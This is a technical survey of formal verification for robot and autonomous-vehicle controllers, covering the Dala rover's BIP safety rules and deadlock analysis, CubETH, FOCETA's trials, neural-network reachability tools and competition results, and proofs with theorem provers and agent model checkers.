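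*A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that translates these description files into BIP. All modules share a template, so one translation scheme covers them. A message box receives requests. Each service that takes time to run gets a controller, which checks parameters and handles cancellation, and an activity, which carries out the service. Timers set the pace of execution, posters record the age of their data, and a lock stops two tasks from changing the same data at once. The translation leaves the original C and C++ functions unchanged and attaches them to the activities' transitions.

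The team translated 13 modules, each into 20 to 56 atomic components. The translation restricts each service to one activity at a time in BIP, whereas GenoM allows several. The team worked around this for the battery by giving each device its own power request.

### Safety rules as connectors

By itself, the translated model carries out whatever the upper level requests, including mistakes in hand-written procedures. The team therefore added safety rules as connectors between modules or services:

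| Rule | Response to a violation |
|---|---|
| GoTo needs a successful SetParams and SetSpeed first | reject GoTo |
| No driving during a high-resolution photograph | reject the request to drive |
| No driving while communicating with the orbiter | stop driving when a request to communicate arrives |
| Total power must stay within the supply's capacity | reject the new device |
| The wheels' speed command must be at most 10 ticks old | stop driving |

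A rule that rejects requests needs two connectors with opposite guards. For the battery, one connector starts the device if

$$P_{\text{used}} + P_{\text{new}} \le P_{\max},$$

and the other rejects the request if the sum is larger. Suppose devices are using 80 W of a 100 W supply and the camera requests 30 W. The BIP engine evaluates the guards, finds the starting interaction disabled and the rejecting one enabled, and executes the rejection. The upper level receives an error message and can change its plan.

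The engine thus runs the rover from the same kind of model that D-Finder analyses. An earlier LAAS controller, R²C, filtered requests using its own model and its own record of the rover's state, which could differ from GenoM's. The team also filmed a complete mission in which they injected faults. The engine blocked the unsafe actions and reported them to the upper level, which took corrective action. The film shows that the mechanism works for the faults the team chose, but not how often it would fail.

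### Deadlocks in the modules and in the rules

Every added rule removes behaviour and so can create a deadlock. D-Finder checked the modules separately and then a combined model of five of them: the laser scanner, Aspect, NDD, RFLEX and Antenna, which simulates communication with the orbiter. Verimag reports that only the incremental method succeeded on all the modules. For the combined model, it lists 198 components, 926 locations and a time of 5 min 5 s. The 2013 paper lists the same time and number of locations but 171 components, so the two tables probably describe the same run and one of the component counts is wrong. The paper gives the number of states as $2.9 \times 10^{90}$.

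The check found one deadlock inside Antenna and another inside NDD, and the team corrected both. In Antenna, a component took a lock and never released it. The NDD deadlock was a circle of components waiting for each other:

1. The timer for incoming requests had reached its limit and was waiting for the message box.
2. The message box had cancelled GoTo and was waiting to start the Stop service, but the services still running were incompatible with it.
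3. Those services could finish only when the scheduler ran them again.
4. The scheduler was waiting for its own timer.
5. The scheduler's timer could not advance, because all timers had to tick together and the request timer was stuck.

Together, these five conditions freeze the module while it is handling a request to stop, although each looks reasonable by itself. The team's repair lets the other timers tick when the request timer cannot.

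Another deadlock came from a safety rule that let NDD read Aspect's obstacle map only while the map's age was below 5. When the map became too old, NDD's scheduler blocked and its timer stopped. Aspect's timers shared the same tick, so they stopped too and nothing could refresh the map. The invariants alone could not show that the module would reach this state, but the team described a sequence of requests that could lead to it: initialise NDD, start GoTo, then request initialisation again and cancel it almost immediately.

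Their first repair cancelled GoTo whenever the map was too old. D-Finder found that the repaired system could still deadlock if GoTo was already being cancelled, because GoTo could not then take part in a second cancellation. The final connector makes GoTo's participation optional. This is the study's best argument for the tool, because an engineer could easily have accepted the first repair after a few successful test drives.

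The team also checked rules about order, which Verimag calls causality, such as the rule that GoTo must follow SetParams. One such check first took 1003 seconds. The researchers then loosened synchronisations with components not directly involved in the rule, which allowed more behaviour and simplified the invariants, and the proof took 17 seconds. The result also holds for the original model because the loosened one is an over-approximation, but this shortcut would not work for deadlocks.

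### Run-time cost, and what the proofs leave out

Bensalem and colleagues compared the BIP version with the original GenoM software on a short mission, averaging five runs of each.

| | GenoM | BIP |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time, all modules | 27 s | 279 s |
| Processor use near the end | 6.3% | 52% |
| Processor time, wheel controller | 1.7 s | 108 s |

The mission took about four and a half minutes with either version, and BIP was only about 4 seconds slower. The rover had spare processing power, which a smaller robot might not have, and much of the mission consisted of waiting for wheels and cameras to move. The BIP engine repeatedly computed every possible interaction, even when none could happen, and limiting it to 25 rounds per second halved the load. To make the comparison fair, the team left the safety rules out of the BIP model, so the figures exclude the overhead of checking those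 rules, which are the main reason to use BIP here.

The proofs do not cover the C and C++ functions inside the modules. The combined model has 21,284 lines of BIP, compared with more than half a million lines of C on the rover. BIP assumes that the code on each transition finishes and has no side effects. If a function in NDD loops forever, the module hangs even though the model has no deadlock. If the function computes the wrong direction, the rover can hit a rock even if every rule in the table holds.

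The model also leaves out the rover's physical behaviour. "Not driving" means the service that drives the wheels is inactive, so a rover sliding down a slope counts as stationary. Age limits are measured in ticks, which last at least 10 milliseconds but can last longer, so a speed command that is 10 ticks old may be more than a tenth of a second old. To guarantee that Dala stops before an obstacle, engineers would have to add an upper bound on tick length, a model of braking and a contract for the laser.

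### CubETH and construction from verified patterns

*Robust Software Development for University-Built Satellites* (Ivanov and Bliudze, 2017) describes the use of BIP for CubETH, a Swiss satellite project. The planned satellite is a 10 cm cube meant to test cheap satellite-navigation receivers in orbit. Its central software collects temperatures, battery voltages and other data from the subsystems and sends them commands.

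A student first designed a BIP model of the complete software, with 56 atomic components. The generated program did not fit into the memory of the satellite's engineering model, so the team cut the BIP model to 19 components and 60 connectors. The smaller program ran on the board and took 6 milliseconds per step, well within the requirement of one step every 2 seconds.

Formal verification of the complete model failed. The available tools accepted only part of the BIP language and required the external C and C++ code to be removed by hand, and the model had too many states. Errors could also have entered the model before verification, because its designer drew it as diagrams and then typed the BIP code manually.

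The project then tried to build the required properties into the model from the start. In BIP, an *architecture* is a reusable pattern of connectors, priorities and coordinating components that enforces a property on any suitable components an engineer plugs in. The semaphore that prevents two tasks from being busy at once is a simple example. Researchers can check a pattern on a few components and then extend the result to any number, usually by induction.

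Patterns can also be combined. If pattern $\mathcal{A}_1$ enforces the safety property $\Phi_1$ and $\mathcal{A}_2$ enforces $\Phi_2$, their combination $\mathcal{A}_1 \oplus \mathcal{A}_2$ enforces $\Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2$. Researchers used this method to write a second CubETH model from scratch. They started with a few simple components and added a pattern for each safety property they had derived from the requirements.

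The combination can still deadlock. For example, one pattern might let the transmitter start only after the camera has switched off, while another lets the camera switch off only after the transmitter has started. Each device would then wait for the other indefinitely, without breaking either rule. The researchers therefore ran D-Finder on the second model, and it proved freedom from deadlock without leaving any possible deadlocks to examine.

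This is a better result than the failed check of the first model, but the safety properties were established only for the second model, and the program that ran on the board came from the first. Any property without a pattern also needs separate verification. CubETH does show that a design can be much easier to verify if engineers choose its structure with verification in mind, although the comparison is informal because the two models are not identical.

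### FOCETA's parking car and infusion pump

Neither Dala nor CubETH relied on learned control. FOCETA's trials did include learned components, and the balance of evidence shifted from proof to testing.

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the automated valet parking trial conducted entirely in simulation at DENSO, a car-parts manufacturer. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and the car parks itself. The car's object detector and path-following controller are learned, while its planner and emergency brake are conventional.

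The main test scenario has two pedestrians walking out from between parked cars. The nearer one hides the other, who then steps in front of the car. The car's top speed is 2.8 m/s and its brake must deliver at least 7 m/s², so braking takes only about 0.6 m. Safety therefore depends mainly on whether the detector finds the second pedestrian in time.

The project applied several kinds of check, which differ in how much of them is formal:

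| Check | Formal part | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement analysis | requirements in temporal logic, search for gaps and contradictions | none |
| Scenario search with the tool OpenSBT | none | simulated drives |
| Safety score for the detector | a mathematical definition of a safe detection | images with known answers |
| Perception monitor | none | comparison with estimates of depth and motion |
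| Safety shield | a shield computed from a safety specification | warnings from the perception monitor |

OpenSBT uses the result of each simulated drive to choose the next, and so moves towards scenarios in which the car fails.

The safety score depends on how much of the real pedestrian lies inside the box that the detector draws, and on distance. Checking the detector against this score is better described as a test with a formally defined pass mark, because it covers only the images that someone has run, although Esen and Liao call it formal verification. They also used the score to retrain the detector. On synthetic images from a simulator, this produced about as many accurate detections as training for ordinary accuracy, and fewer unsafe ones.

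The perception monitor caught a fault that the detector could not report. The detector's training images contained no animals, and it usually missed an animal placed in the car park. The monitor compared the detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion. When these disagreed, it raised the risk level and the shield stopped the car. Esen and Liao propose adding animals to the training images. That would close this gap but leave others, because nobody can list every object that might appear in a car park.

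In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) wrote the parking car's safety argument as a program that calls the testing and verification tools and collects their results. If a requirement changes, the program identifies which parts of the argument are out of date. This tracking is useful, but the example code records the claim about scenario testing after OpenSBT has run and produced its files, without checking whether the files contain failures. A reader of the finished argument would still have to open the files to find out. Sorokin and colleagues call the work preliminary and did not aim for a complete safety case.

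FOCETA's medical trial concerned a pump that adjusts the dose of an anaesthetic to keep the patient at a target depth of anaesthesia. Its control strategy was a learned neural network. CORDIS lists laboratory tests of the control software and of real hardware connected to a simulation, along with monitors that detect abnormal situations, but it reports no proof about the network. The project also used *specification mining*, which derives formal statements from recorded behaviour. These statements describe what the pump did in the recordings, so a doctor or engineer still has to decide whether that behaviour is right.

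The project did develop some proofs about networks. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic solver to determine whether two networks give similar outputs for every input. An engineer who replaces a network with a smaller one could use this check to keep the results already established for the old network. The method gives definite answers, but only for networks of limited size.

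In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, FOCETA researchers Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems. They propose statistical guarantees instead, which bound the probability of failure under expected conditions of use. In their workflow, formal verification of a network starts only after searches for wrong or inexplicable decisions have found no errors. Their conclusion about existing methods carries weight because it goes against the interests of people who develop verification tools. The project's favourable accounts of its trials are not independent, since industrial partners, including DENSO and the medical-device company RGB, helped to write the overview by Bensalem and colleagues.

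### A flight controller with redundant sensors

*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, November 2026) applies model-based checking to a conventional controller with faulty sensors. It extends ROSACE, an open-source benchmark controller for an airliner's altitude, vertical speed and airspeed. The extended version uses three copies of each sensor and a *voter*, a component that combines the three readings into one.

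If exactly one pair of readings agrees to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the voter outputs the average of that pair. If all three agree, or no two agree, it outputs the average of all three.

The requirements describe how the aircraft should respond to a command, such as a climb at 2.5 m/s. The vertical speed must settle within 5% of the target, which is 0.125 m/s, in at most 10 seconds:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,\bigl(|v - v_{\text{target}}| \le 0.125\bigr).$$

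Here $\Diamond_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds" and $\Box$ means "from then on". The other requirements limit the overshoot, the response time and the remaining error. With the study's values, the first requirement implies the last, so only three are independent.

The model checker nuXmv uses a simplified model of the aircraft to generate scenarios that cover chosen combinations of faults. A simulator then runs each scenario with the full, nonlinear aircraft model, and automatically generated monitors check the requirements. The method formally guarantees that the scenarios cover the chosen combinations, but it does not prove that the aircraft meets its requirements in every possible run.

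With single sensors, the climb met all requirements at the normal noise level. When the researchers increased the noise variance tenfold (typical errors of about 0.4 m/s for vertical speed), the aircraft no longer settled within its limits. A sensor whose reading slowly shrank towards zero had the same effect. With three copies of a sensor, one of them faulty, the aircraft met every requirement at that noise level and at the slow rates of decline.

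That last result follows almost directly from the voter's definition. Healthy sensors in the model are perfect, so two healthy copies always give the same, correct reading. The voter ignores the faulty copy if it differs from them by more than $\varepsilon$; otherwise, the average is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/3$. This argument covers every fault in a single copy, including faults that nobody simulated, and a compositional proof could use the result as the voter's guarantee.

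Readings from real sensors are never exactly equal, which exposes a gap in the published definition. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 m/s and the readings are 2.20, 2.35 and 2.50 m/s, the middle reading agrees with both others, but they do not agree with each other. The formula covers full agreement, full disagreement and a single agreeing pair, so it gives no output here. The designers should specify what the implemented voter does in this case.

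For comparison, the same researchers analysed the single-sensor version with ordinary simulation tools, and the two methods gave identical verdicts in all 56 cases in their table. Both methods simulated the same aircraft model, so they were likely to agree. The researchers claim that the new method gives better control over which faults the tests cover and takes less manual work. They rate the effort of encoding and checking the requirements as "high" for ordinary simulation and "low" for their own method, but give no working hours for either.

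## Proofs that include a neural or agent-based controller

FOCETA reported no proof about the neural network that controls its infusion pump. Such a proof would have to cover the closed loop of network, pump and patient. One approach is to compute every state the loop can reach, step by step. Another is to prove a property of the network alone and use it as a lemma in a longer proof. Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping learning out of the component that makes the decisions.

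### Closed-loop reachability

A reachability tool starts from a set of possible states instead of a single state. For each control period, it does the following:

1. Compute bounds on the network's output over the whole set.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the *plant* (the physical process under control) can reach during the period with any of those outputs.
3. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then start the next period from the states possible at the end of this one.

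Suppose $x$ is a robot's distance from the centre line of a corridor, and each step changes it to $x + N(x)$. The network $N$ has two neurons:

$$N(x) = -\tfrac12\max(0,x) + \tfrac12\max(0,-x),$$

which is just $-x/2$. The robot therefore halves its distance from the centre line at every step, and if it starts anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, it is within $[-0.5, 0.5]$ one step later.

A tool that records only upper and lower bounds gets a much worse result. Over $[-1, 1]$ the network's output lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and adding the two intervals gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$. This includes the case where $x = 1$ and the network outputs $+0.5$, although the output at $x = 1$ is always $-0.5$, because the tool does not track how the command depends on the state. The next interval is $[-2.25, 2.25]$, so with walls at a distance of 2 the tool reports a possible collision after two steps. After ten steps its bound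 is about 58, while the real robot is within 0.001 of the centre line.

Splitting the starting set gives tighter bounds. If the tool analyses the piece $[0.9, 1.0]$ separately, the output is in $[-0.5, -0.45]$ and the next state is in $[0.4, 0.55]$. The width still grows by 50% at each step, but it starts from 0.1 instead of 2. Covering $[-1, 1]$ takes 20 such pieces, and covering six variables this finely would take 64 million pieces.

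A tool can get tighter bounds by keeping the link between the state and the controller's output. For example, it can describe the output as $-0.5x + e$, where the error $e$ is at most 0.05 in size. The next state is then $0.5x + e$, and the bound on $|x|$ shrinks from 1 to 0.55 after one step and 0.325 after two. Most current tools use a version of this idea. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. A *zonotope* describes a set by a centre and a list of directions, and variables that share a direction vary together.

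These methods still add a new error at every step, and the loop carries earlier errors forward. If a loop enlarged existing errors by 20% per step and each step added an error of 0.05, the total would exceed 9 after 20 steps. This is the main reason most such proofs cover a limited time. Tools of this kind rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026).

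A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. The set $[-1, 1]$ is an easy one to verify for the corridor robot. From any state in it, the linked bound keeps the next state within $[-0.55, 0.55]$, which is inside $[-1, 1]$, so checking one step is enough. Finding an invariant set is far harder for a car with several state variables and a large network.

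### Verisig and star sets

Tools differ in how they get a network's nonlinear functions into this calculation. Verisig, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania, turns the network into a hybrid automaton. It relies on the fact that common smooth activation functions solve simple differential equations. For a neuron that outputs $\tanh(s)$, let

$$\frac{dg}{d\tau} = s\,(1 - g^2), \qquad g(0) = 0.$$

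The solution is $g(\tau) = \tanh(s\tau)$, so $g$ equals the neuron's output after one unit of the artificial time $\tau$. Each layer of the network becomes a location in which all its neurons evolve together while the plant's state stays constant. Flow\*, an existing tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, can then analyse the network and the plant with the same Taylor models.

This translation doesn't work for the popular activation function ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, s)$ and has a kink at zero. *Star sets* suit ReLU better. A star set has the form

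$$\{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; A\alpha \le b\,\},$$

where the vectors $c$ and $v_i$ fix its position and directions, and linear inequalities restrict the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The linear part of a layer changes only the vectors. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, the tool splits the set. One half gets the extra inequality $s \ge 0$ and keeps the value, and the other gets $s \le 0$ and sets the value to zero. The result is exact, but 50 undecided neurons could produce about $10^{15}$ sets. A faster variant keeps a single set and replaces the kink with a triangle that contains it. For inputs from −1 to 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0.

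### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that runs all entries on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmarks for neural network controllers. The table shows computing times in seconds for three of the tools on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
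|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 × 20 | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 4 | 40 s | not verified | – | not verified |

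None of the 12 benchmarks has a controller with more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The verified, falsified and undecided cases were essentially the same as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster on several of them.

The quadrotor must climb to a target height and stay there. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, so its starting set had a trillionth of the original volume. On the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its computed set "explodes over time", Sasaki and colleagues write. They attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

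How a network was trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the designers trained one on sets of uncertain states and the other on single states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster.

Some results cover less than the requirement as written. An aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose after an advisory. The tools instead analyzed the system with the pilot following one fixed rule, either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. With a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the system is safe under the first rule and unsafe under the second.

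Whether a system meets its requirement can also depend on how often the controller updates. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously, while the benchmarks specify fixed intervals. For a pendulum whose controller updates 20 times a second, the other three tools proved the requirement, but the same network violates it when it updates continuously.

### Verification by sub-task

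A longer task can be cut into stages short enough for a reachability tool. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did this for a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car. Their tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straight sections, and 90-degree and 120-degree turns to the left and right. Each segment type $q$ has an entry region $Pre_q$ and an exit region $Post_q$, and the proof has two obligations:

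- **Mode safety and progress.** From every state in $Pre_q$, the car reaches $Post_q$ within a bounded time without touching a wall.
- **Switching safety.** Every state in $Post_q$ lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

Together these cover tracks of any length. A car that starts in a segment's entry region safely reaches the exit region, which puts it in the next segment's entry region, and the argument repeats. The entry and exit regions therefore act as a segment-level invariant, and the reachability tool only has to analyze one segment at a time.

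The car has no map and measures distances to the walls with a LiDAR, a laser sensor. A separate network, the *mode predictor*, uses these measurements to estimate which segment the car is in and selects the controller. Ivanov and colleagues don't assume that this estimate is right. The predictor may choose the controller for a straight section before a sharp turn comes into view, and they have to prove that the car is safe anyway.

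Writing the regions by hand would be difficult, so an algorithm finds them from simulations. It starts with small boxes and simulates the car from random points inside them. If a run starts in one box and ends outside the next, the algorithm enlarges the next box to include the end point. If a box would have to include a state that leads to a crash, the algorithm fails.

For the LiDAR version, the entry region is 8 cm wide in a corridor 1.5 m across. The car's heading must be within about a quarter of a degree of the corridor's direction, and its speed must be 2.4 m/s. The researchers enlarged the regions slightly for the proof, but the proof still doesn't cover a car that starts from rest or 30 cm from a wall.

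Verifying even one turn took a lot of computation. The controller sets the steering only ten times a second, and the car moves 24 cm between updates, so it may be well into a segment when the next controller takes over. To account for this, the researchers split each entry region into 1,000 pieces and verified each piece separately with Verisig.

| Segment | Pieces | Average time per piece | Part spent on the networks |
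|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 1,000 | 5.8 h | 0.31 h |
| 90 degrees left | 1,000 | 7.1 h | 0.35 h |
| 120 degrees right | 1,000 | 12.2 h | 0.58 h |
| 120 degrees left | 1,000 | 11.4 h | 0.53 h |

The running times of the pieces total about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core. Only about 5% of that time went on the networks, and much of the rest went on the laser. When a ray might hit either of two walls, depending on where in the set the car is, the tool must follow both cases, and some pieces split into more than 70 branches. This is why the researchers used 21 laser rays instead of the sensor's 1,081.

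Straight sections can have any length, so they need their own induction. The researchers found a set of positions and headings that the car keeps returning to. They proved that the car reaches this set from the entry region and then always returns to it after a fixed number of steps, further along the track and without hitting a wall.

Dividing the task also helped with training. Single networks trained on one complete track, with up to 256 neurons in each of two layers, never safely finished a lap. Two small controllers, one for each type of right turn, were enough for all five segment types, because the left turns use mirrored inputs and the straight sections reuse the 90-degree controller.

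### When a sub-task cannot be verified

Ivanov and colleagues' method stops if any segment fails. The engineers then change the training reward or the initial regions and start again. They needed three or four rounds before every segment passed. A failed segment does not invalidate the proofs for the others, so tracks without that segment would still be covered. But a car that doesn't know its route in advance can't choose to avoid a failed segment, such as a sharp left turn.

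When there are several routes to the goal, a method can go around the failure. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, consider a robot that crosses a grid of nine rooms while random disturbances push it off course. For each step from room to room, they train a controller together with a second network $V$, which serves as a certificate. $V$ is never negative, and it has to satisfy

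$$V \le 1 \text{ at the start}, \qquad V \ge \lambda \text{ in unsafe states}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(\text{next state})] \le \gamma V,$$

with $\lambda > 1$ and $\gamma < 1$. The last condition applies until the robot reaches its target or $V$ exceeds $\lambda$. A quantity that falls on average at every step rarely grows to $\lambda$ times its starting value, so the robot reaches the target safely with a probability of at least $1 - 1/\lambda$. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which in their example raises the guarantee for $\lambda = 100$ from 99% to 99.87%. There is no time limit in either bound.

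A single controller for the whole trip sometimes collided with a wall, and the attempt to certify it timed out. Several room-to-room controllers also failed, including one on the simplest route. The algorithm found another route made up of three certified steps.

The guarantee weakens with every step because the probabilities multiply. The first step upwards from the starting room has a lower bound of 72.3%, and the next step, to the middle room, has one of 72.2%, so the guarantee for both together is only 52%. The real robot may do much better than these bounds, but they are far too low as guarantees for a safety-critical machine.

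### A network property as a lemma

Daggitt and colleagues use a theorem prover to get guarantees for unlimited time. A theorem prover is a program in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. Their method divides the proof as follows:

$$\psi(N) \quad\wedge\quad \forall f.\;\bigl(\psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the network, $S$ the conventional software around it, $W$ the physical world and $\Phi$ the safety property of the whole system. The left part states that the network has a property $\psi$, and the right part states that the system is safe with any function $f$ that has this property. A specialised solver proves the left part. The theorem prover handles the right part, which does not contain the network's parameters.

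The language Vehicle connects the two. An engineer writes $\psi$ once in Vehicle, which turns it into a training objective for the network, queries for the solver Marabou, and a lemma for the theorem prover. Vehicle can export to Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. With Agda and Rocq, it also keeps a record that identifies the network file Marabou checked. After the network is retrained, only Marabou has to run again. Teuber and colleagues had earlier obtained similar guarantees with a solver and a theorem prover, but they joined the two results by hand on paper.

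#### The car in a crosswind

Their running example is a car on a straight road in a changing crosswind. At step $k$ the wind is $w_k$, the car's distance from the middle of the road is $p_k$, its sideways velocity is $v_k$ and its sensor reads $s_k$:

$$\begin{aligned}
w_{k+1} &= w_k + \delta_{k+1}, & |\delta| &\le 1,\\
p_{k+1} &= p_k + v_k + w_{k+1}, &&\\
s_{k+1} &= p_{k+1} + e_{k+1}, & |e| &\le 0.25,\\
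v_{k+1} &= v_k + N(s_{k+1}, s_k). &&
\end{aligned}$$

The network receives the current and the previous reading and outputs a change of velocity. An ideal output would be $-2s_{k+1} + s_k$, which cancels the car's last movement and takes it back to the middle. The property $\psi$ requires the network to stay close to this. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

$$|N(s_{k+1}, s_k) + 2s_{k+1} - s_k| < 1.25.$$

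To see why this is enough, let $\eta$ be the network's deviation from the ideal output. The next position is $p_{k+2} = p_{k+1} + v_{k+1} + w_{k+2}$. Substituting the equations above, and using $v_k + w_{k+1} = p_{k+1} - p_k$, makes all the earlier positions cancel:

$$p_{k+2} = -2e_{k+1} + e_k + \eta + \delta_{k+2}.$$

The size of the right-hand side is less than $0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3$, so the car stays on a road that extends 3 units to each side. Its next reading is at most 3.25, so the condition for using $\psi$ holds again at the following step and the induction continues. If the car starts in the middle, at rest and with no wind, its first position is at most 1 unit from the middle, which completes the proof.

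For example, suppose the car has moved from 0.5 to 1.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 1.6. The ideal output is −2.7, and $\psi$ allows any output between −3.95 and −1.45. Depending on the network and the wind, the car's next position is between −2.45 and 2.05.

The derivation also shows that if a worse network met a limit of only 1.5 instead of 1.25, the road would have to extend 3.25 units to each side, and Marabou would have to check readings of up to 3.5. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in all four theorem provers.

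#### A device that doses an antibiotic

The larger case study, proved in Rocq, concerns a device that gives the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The concentration at time $t$ after a single dose $D$ follows a standard model:

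$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right),$$

where $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V_d$ is the volume of blood. The concentration from one dose peaks at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a - k_e}.$$

The property $\psi$ requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds the safe limit:

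$$C_{\text{now}} + C(D, t^*) \le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

With the rates in the paper's sample command, $k_a = 3.5$ and $k_e = 4.5$, the peak is about 32% of the concentration the dose would cause if it all entered the blood at once. If the safe limit is 100 units and the patient is at 60, the new dose may add at most 40 units at its peak. The largest safe dose is therefore one that would add 124 units if it all entered the blood at once.

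The proof in Rocq is by induction on the number of doses. Before a new dose, the concentration is safe by the induction hypothesis. After it, the drug left over from earlier doses only declines, because the device must wait at least until the last dose has peaked before giving another. The new dose never adds more than its peak, so the total concentration stays below the limit that $\psi$ guarantees. The full proof has about 1,200 lines, mostly because Rocq requires a justification for every step about derivatives, limits and exponentials.

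This is a stronger kind of result than those in the competition because it covers continuous time without a time limit. Daggitt and colleagues know of no earlier proof like it in a general-purpose theorem prover. The theorem excludes overdoses but does not show that the patient gets enough of the drug, since a network that always outputs a dose of zero also satisfies $\psi$. The proof covers only the inputs that Marabou checked, which are for patients aged 18 to 89, with temperatures of 36.5 to 40 degrees and weights of up to 100 kg. Using another patient's rates requires a new run of Marabou but no change to the induction.

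Both examples also depend on a good choice of $\psi$, which people found by studying the equations. Ivanov and colleagues had already raised this objection to such proofs in 2021. They regard finding a property of the network that makes the loop safe as essentially the same problem as finding an invariant, which is hard in general. In the wind example, the algebra is simple because the old positions cancel. For the racing car, $\psi$ would have to relate 21 laser distances to a steering angle, and it is hard to see what an engineer would write, let alone for networks that process images.

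### Idealised arithmetic, plants and sensors

These proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the machine computes with rounded ones. Between 2 and 4, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, and the rounding errors add up over thousands of operations. The wind proof leaves no margin for these errors, because its four terms sum to exactly 3. An engineer could use Marabou to prove a limit of 1.24 instead and keep the remaining 0.01 for rounding, which should be ample for a small network. Compressing the network to 8-bit numbers to fit a cheap chip makes the errors much larger, so the compressed network needs its own proof.

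The proof also relies on Marabou and Vehicle being correct. Marabou's answer enters Rocq as an axiom, so a bug in either tool could introduce a false axiom, and Rocq would accept it and everything that follows from it. Some solvers can now produce proofs that another program can check. Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect these to Vehicle but have not yet done so.

People wrote all the plant models by hand. The racing car's model has four variables and fixed constants, and it ignores tyre slip, which matters on a real racetrack. The dosing model treats the body as a single compartment, though more detailed models exist. If a patient eliminates the drug at a lower rate than $k_e$, the concentration can exceed the limit even though the theorem is correct.

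Most of the proofs also assume perfect sensing. In most of the competition's benchmarks the network receives the exact state, every laser ray of the racing car returns the true distance, and the dosing network receives the true concentration. The wind example is the exception. It includes a sensor error of 0.25, which shows that an error can be easy to include once its bound is known.

Zheng and colleagues report severe problems of scale and specification in applying formal verification directly to the much larger models now entering vehicles and drones. They recommend focusing proofs on smaller components with clear requirements, including fallback controllers that can take over from the large model.

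### Agent programs whose choices can be checked

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues leave learning out of the decision-maker. In the approach Dennis describes in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, the high-level choices are made by a *rational agent*, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement, such as "there is an obstacle", that may be false. A plan is a rule for what to do given certain beliefs and goals. Learned components may still classify images, and conventional ones may steer, but they only supply beliefs to the agent or carry out its commands.

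An agent program is much easier to search exhaustively than a neural network because it doesn't use exact sensor values. Other software reduces these to facts, such as whether the distance has fallen below a threshold, so the agent has only a modest number of situations to deal with. The model checker AJPF runs the agent's actual code in all of them, which avoids the risk that a separate model differs from the program.

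In a small example, an agent has one plan to stop if there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if there is a path. The requirement is that the agent will try to stop if it believes there is an obstacle. AJPF checks all four combinations of the two beliefs. If the programmer has put the plans in the wrong order, the check fails when the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because it follows the path. According to Dennis, mistakes in handling several things happening at once are typical of what the method finds.

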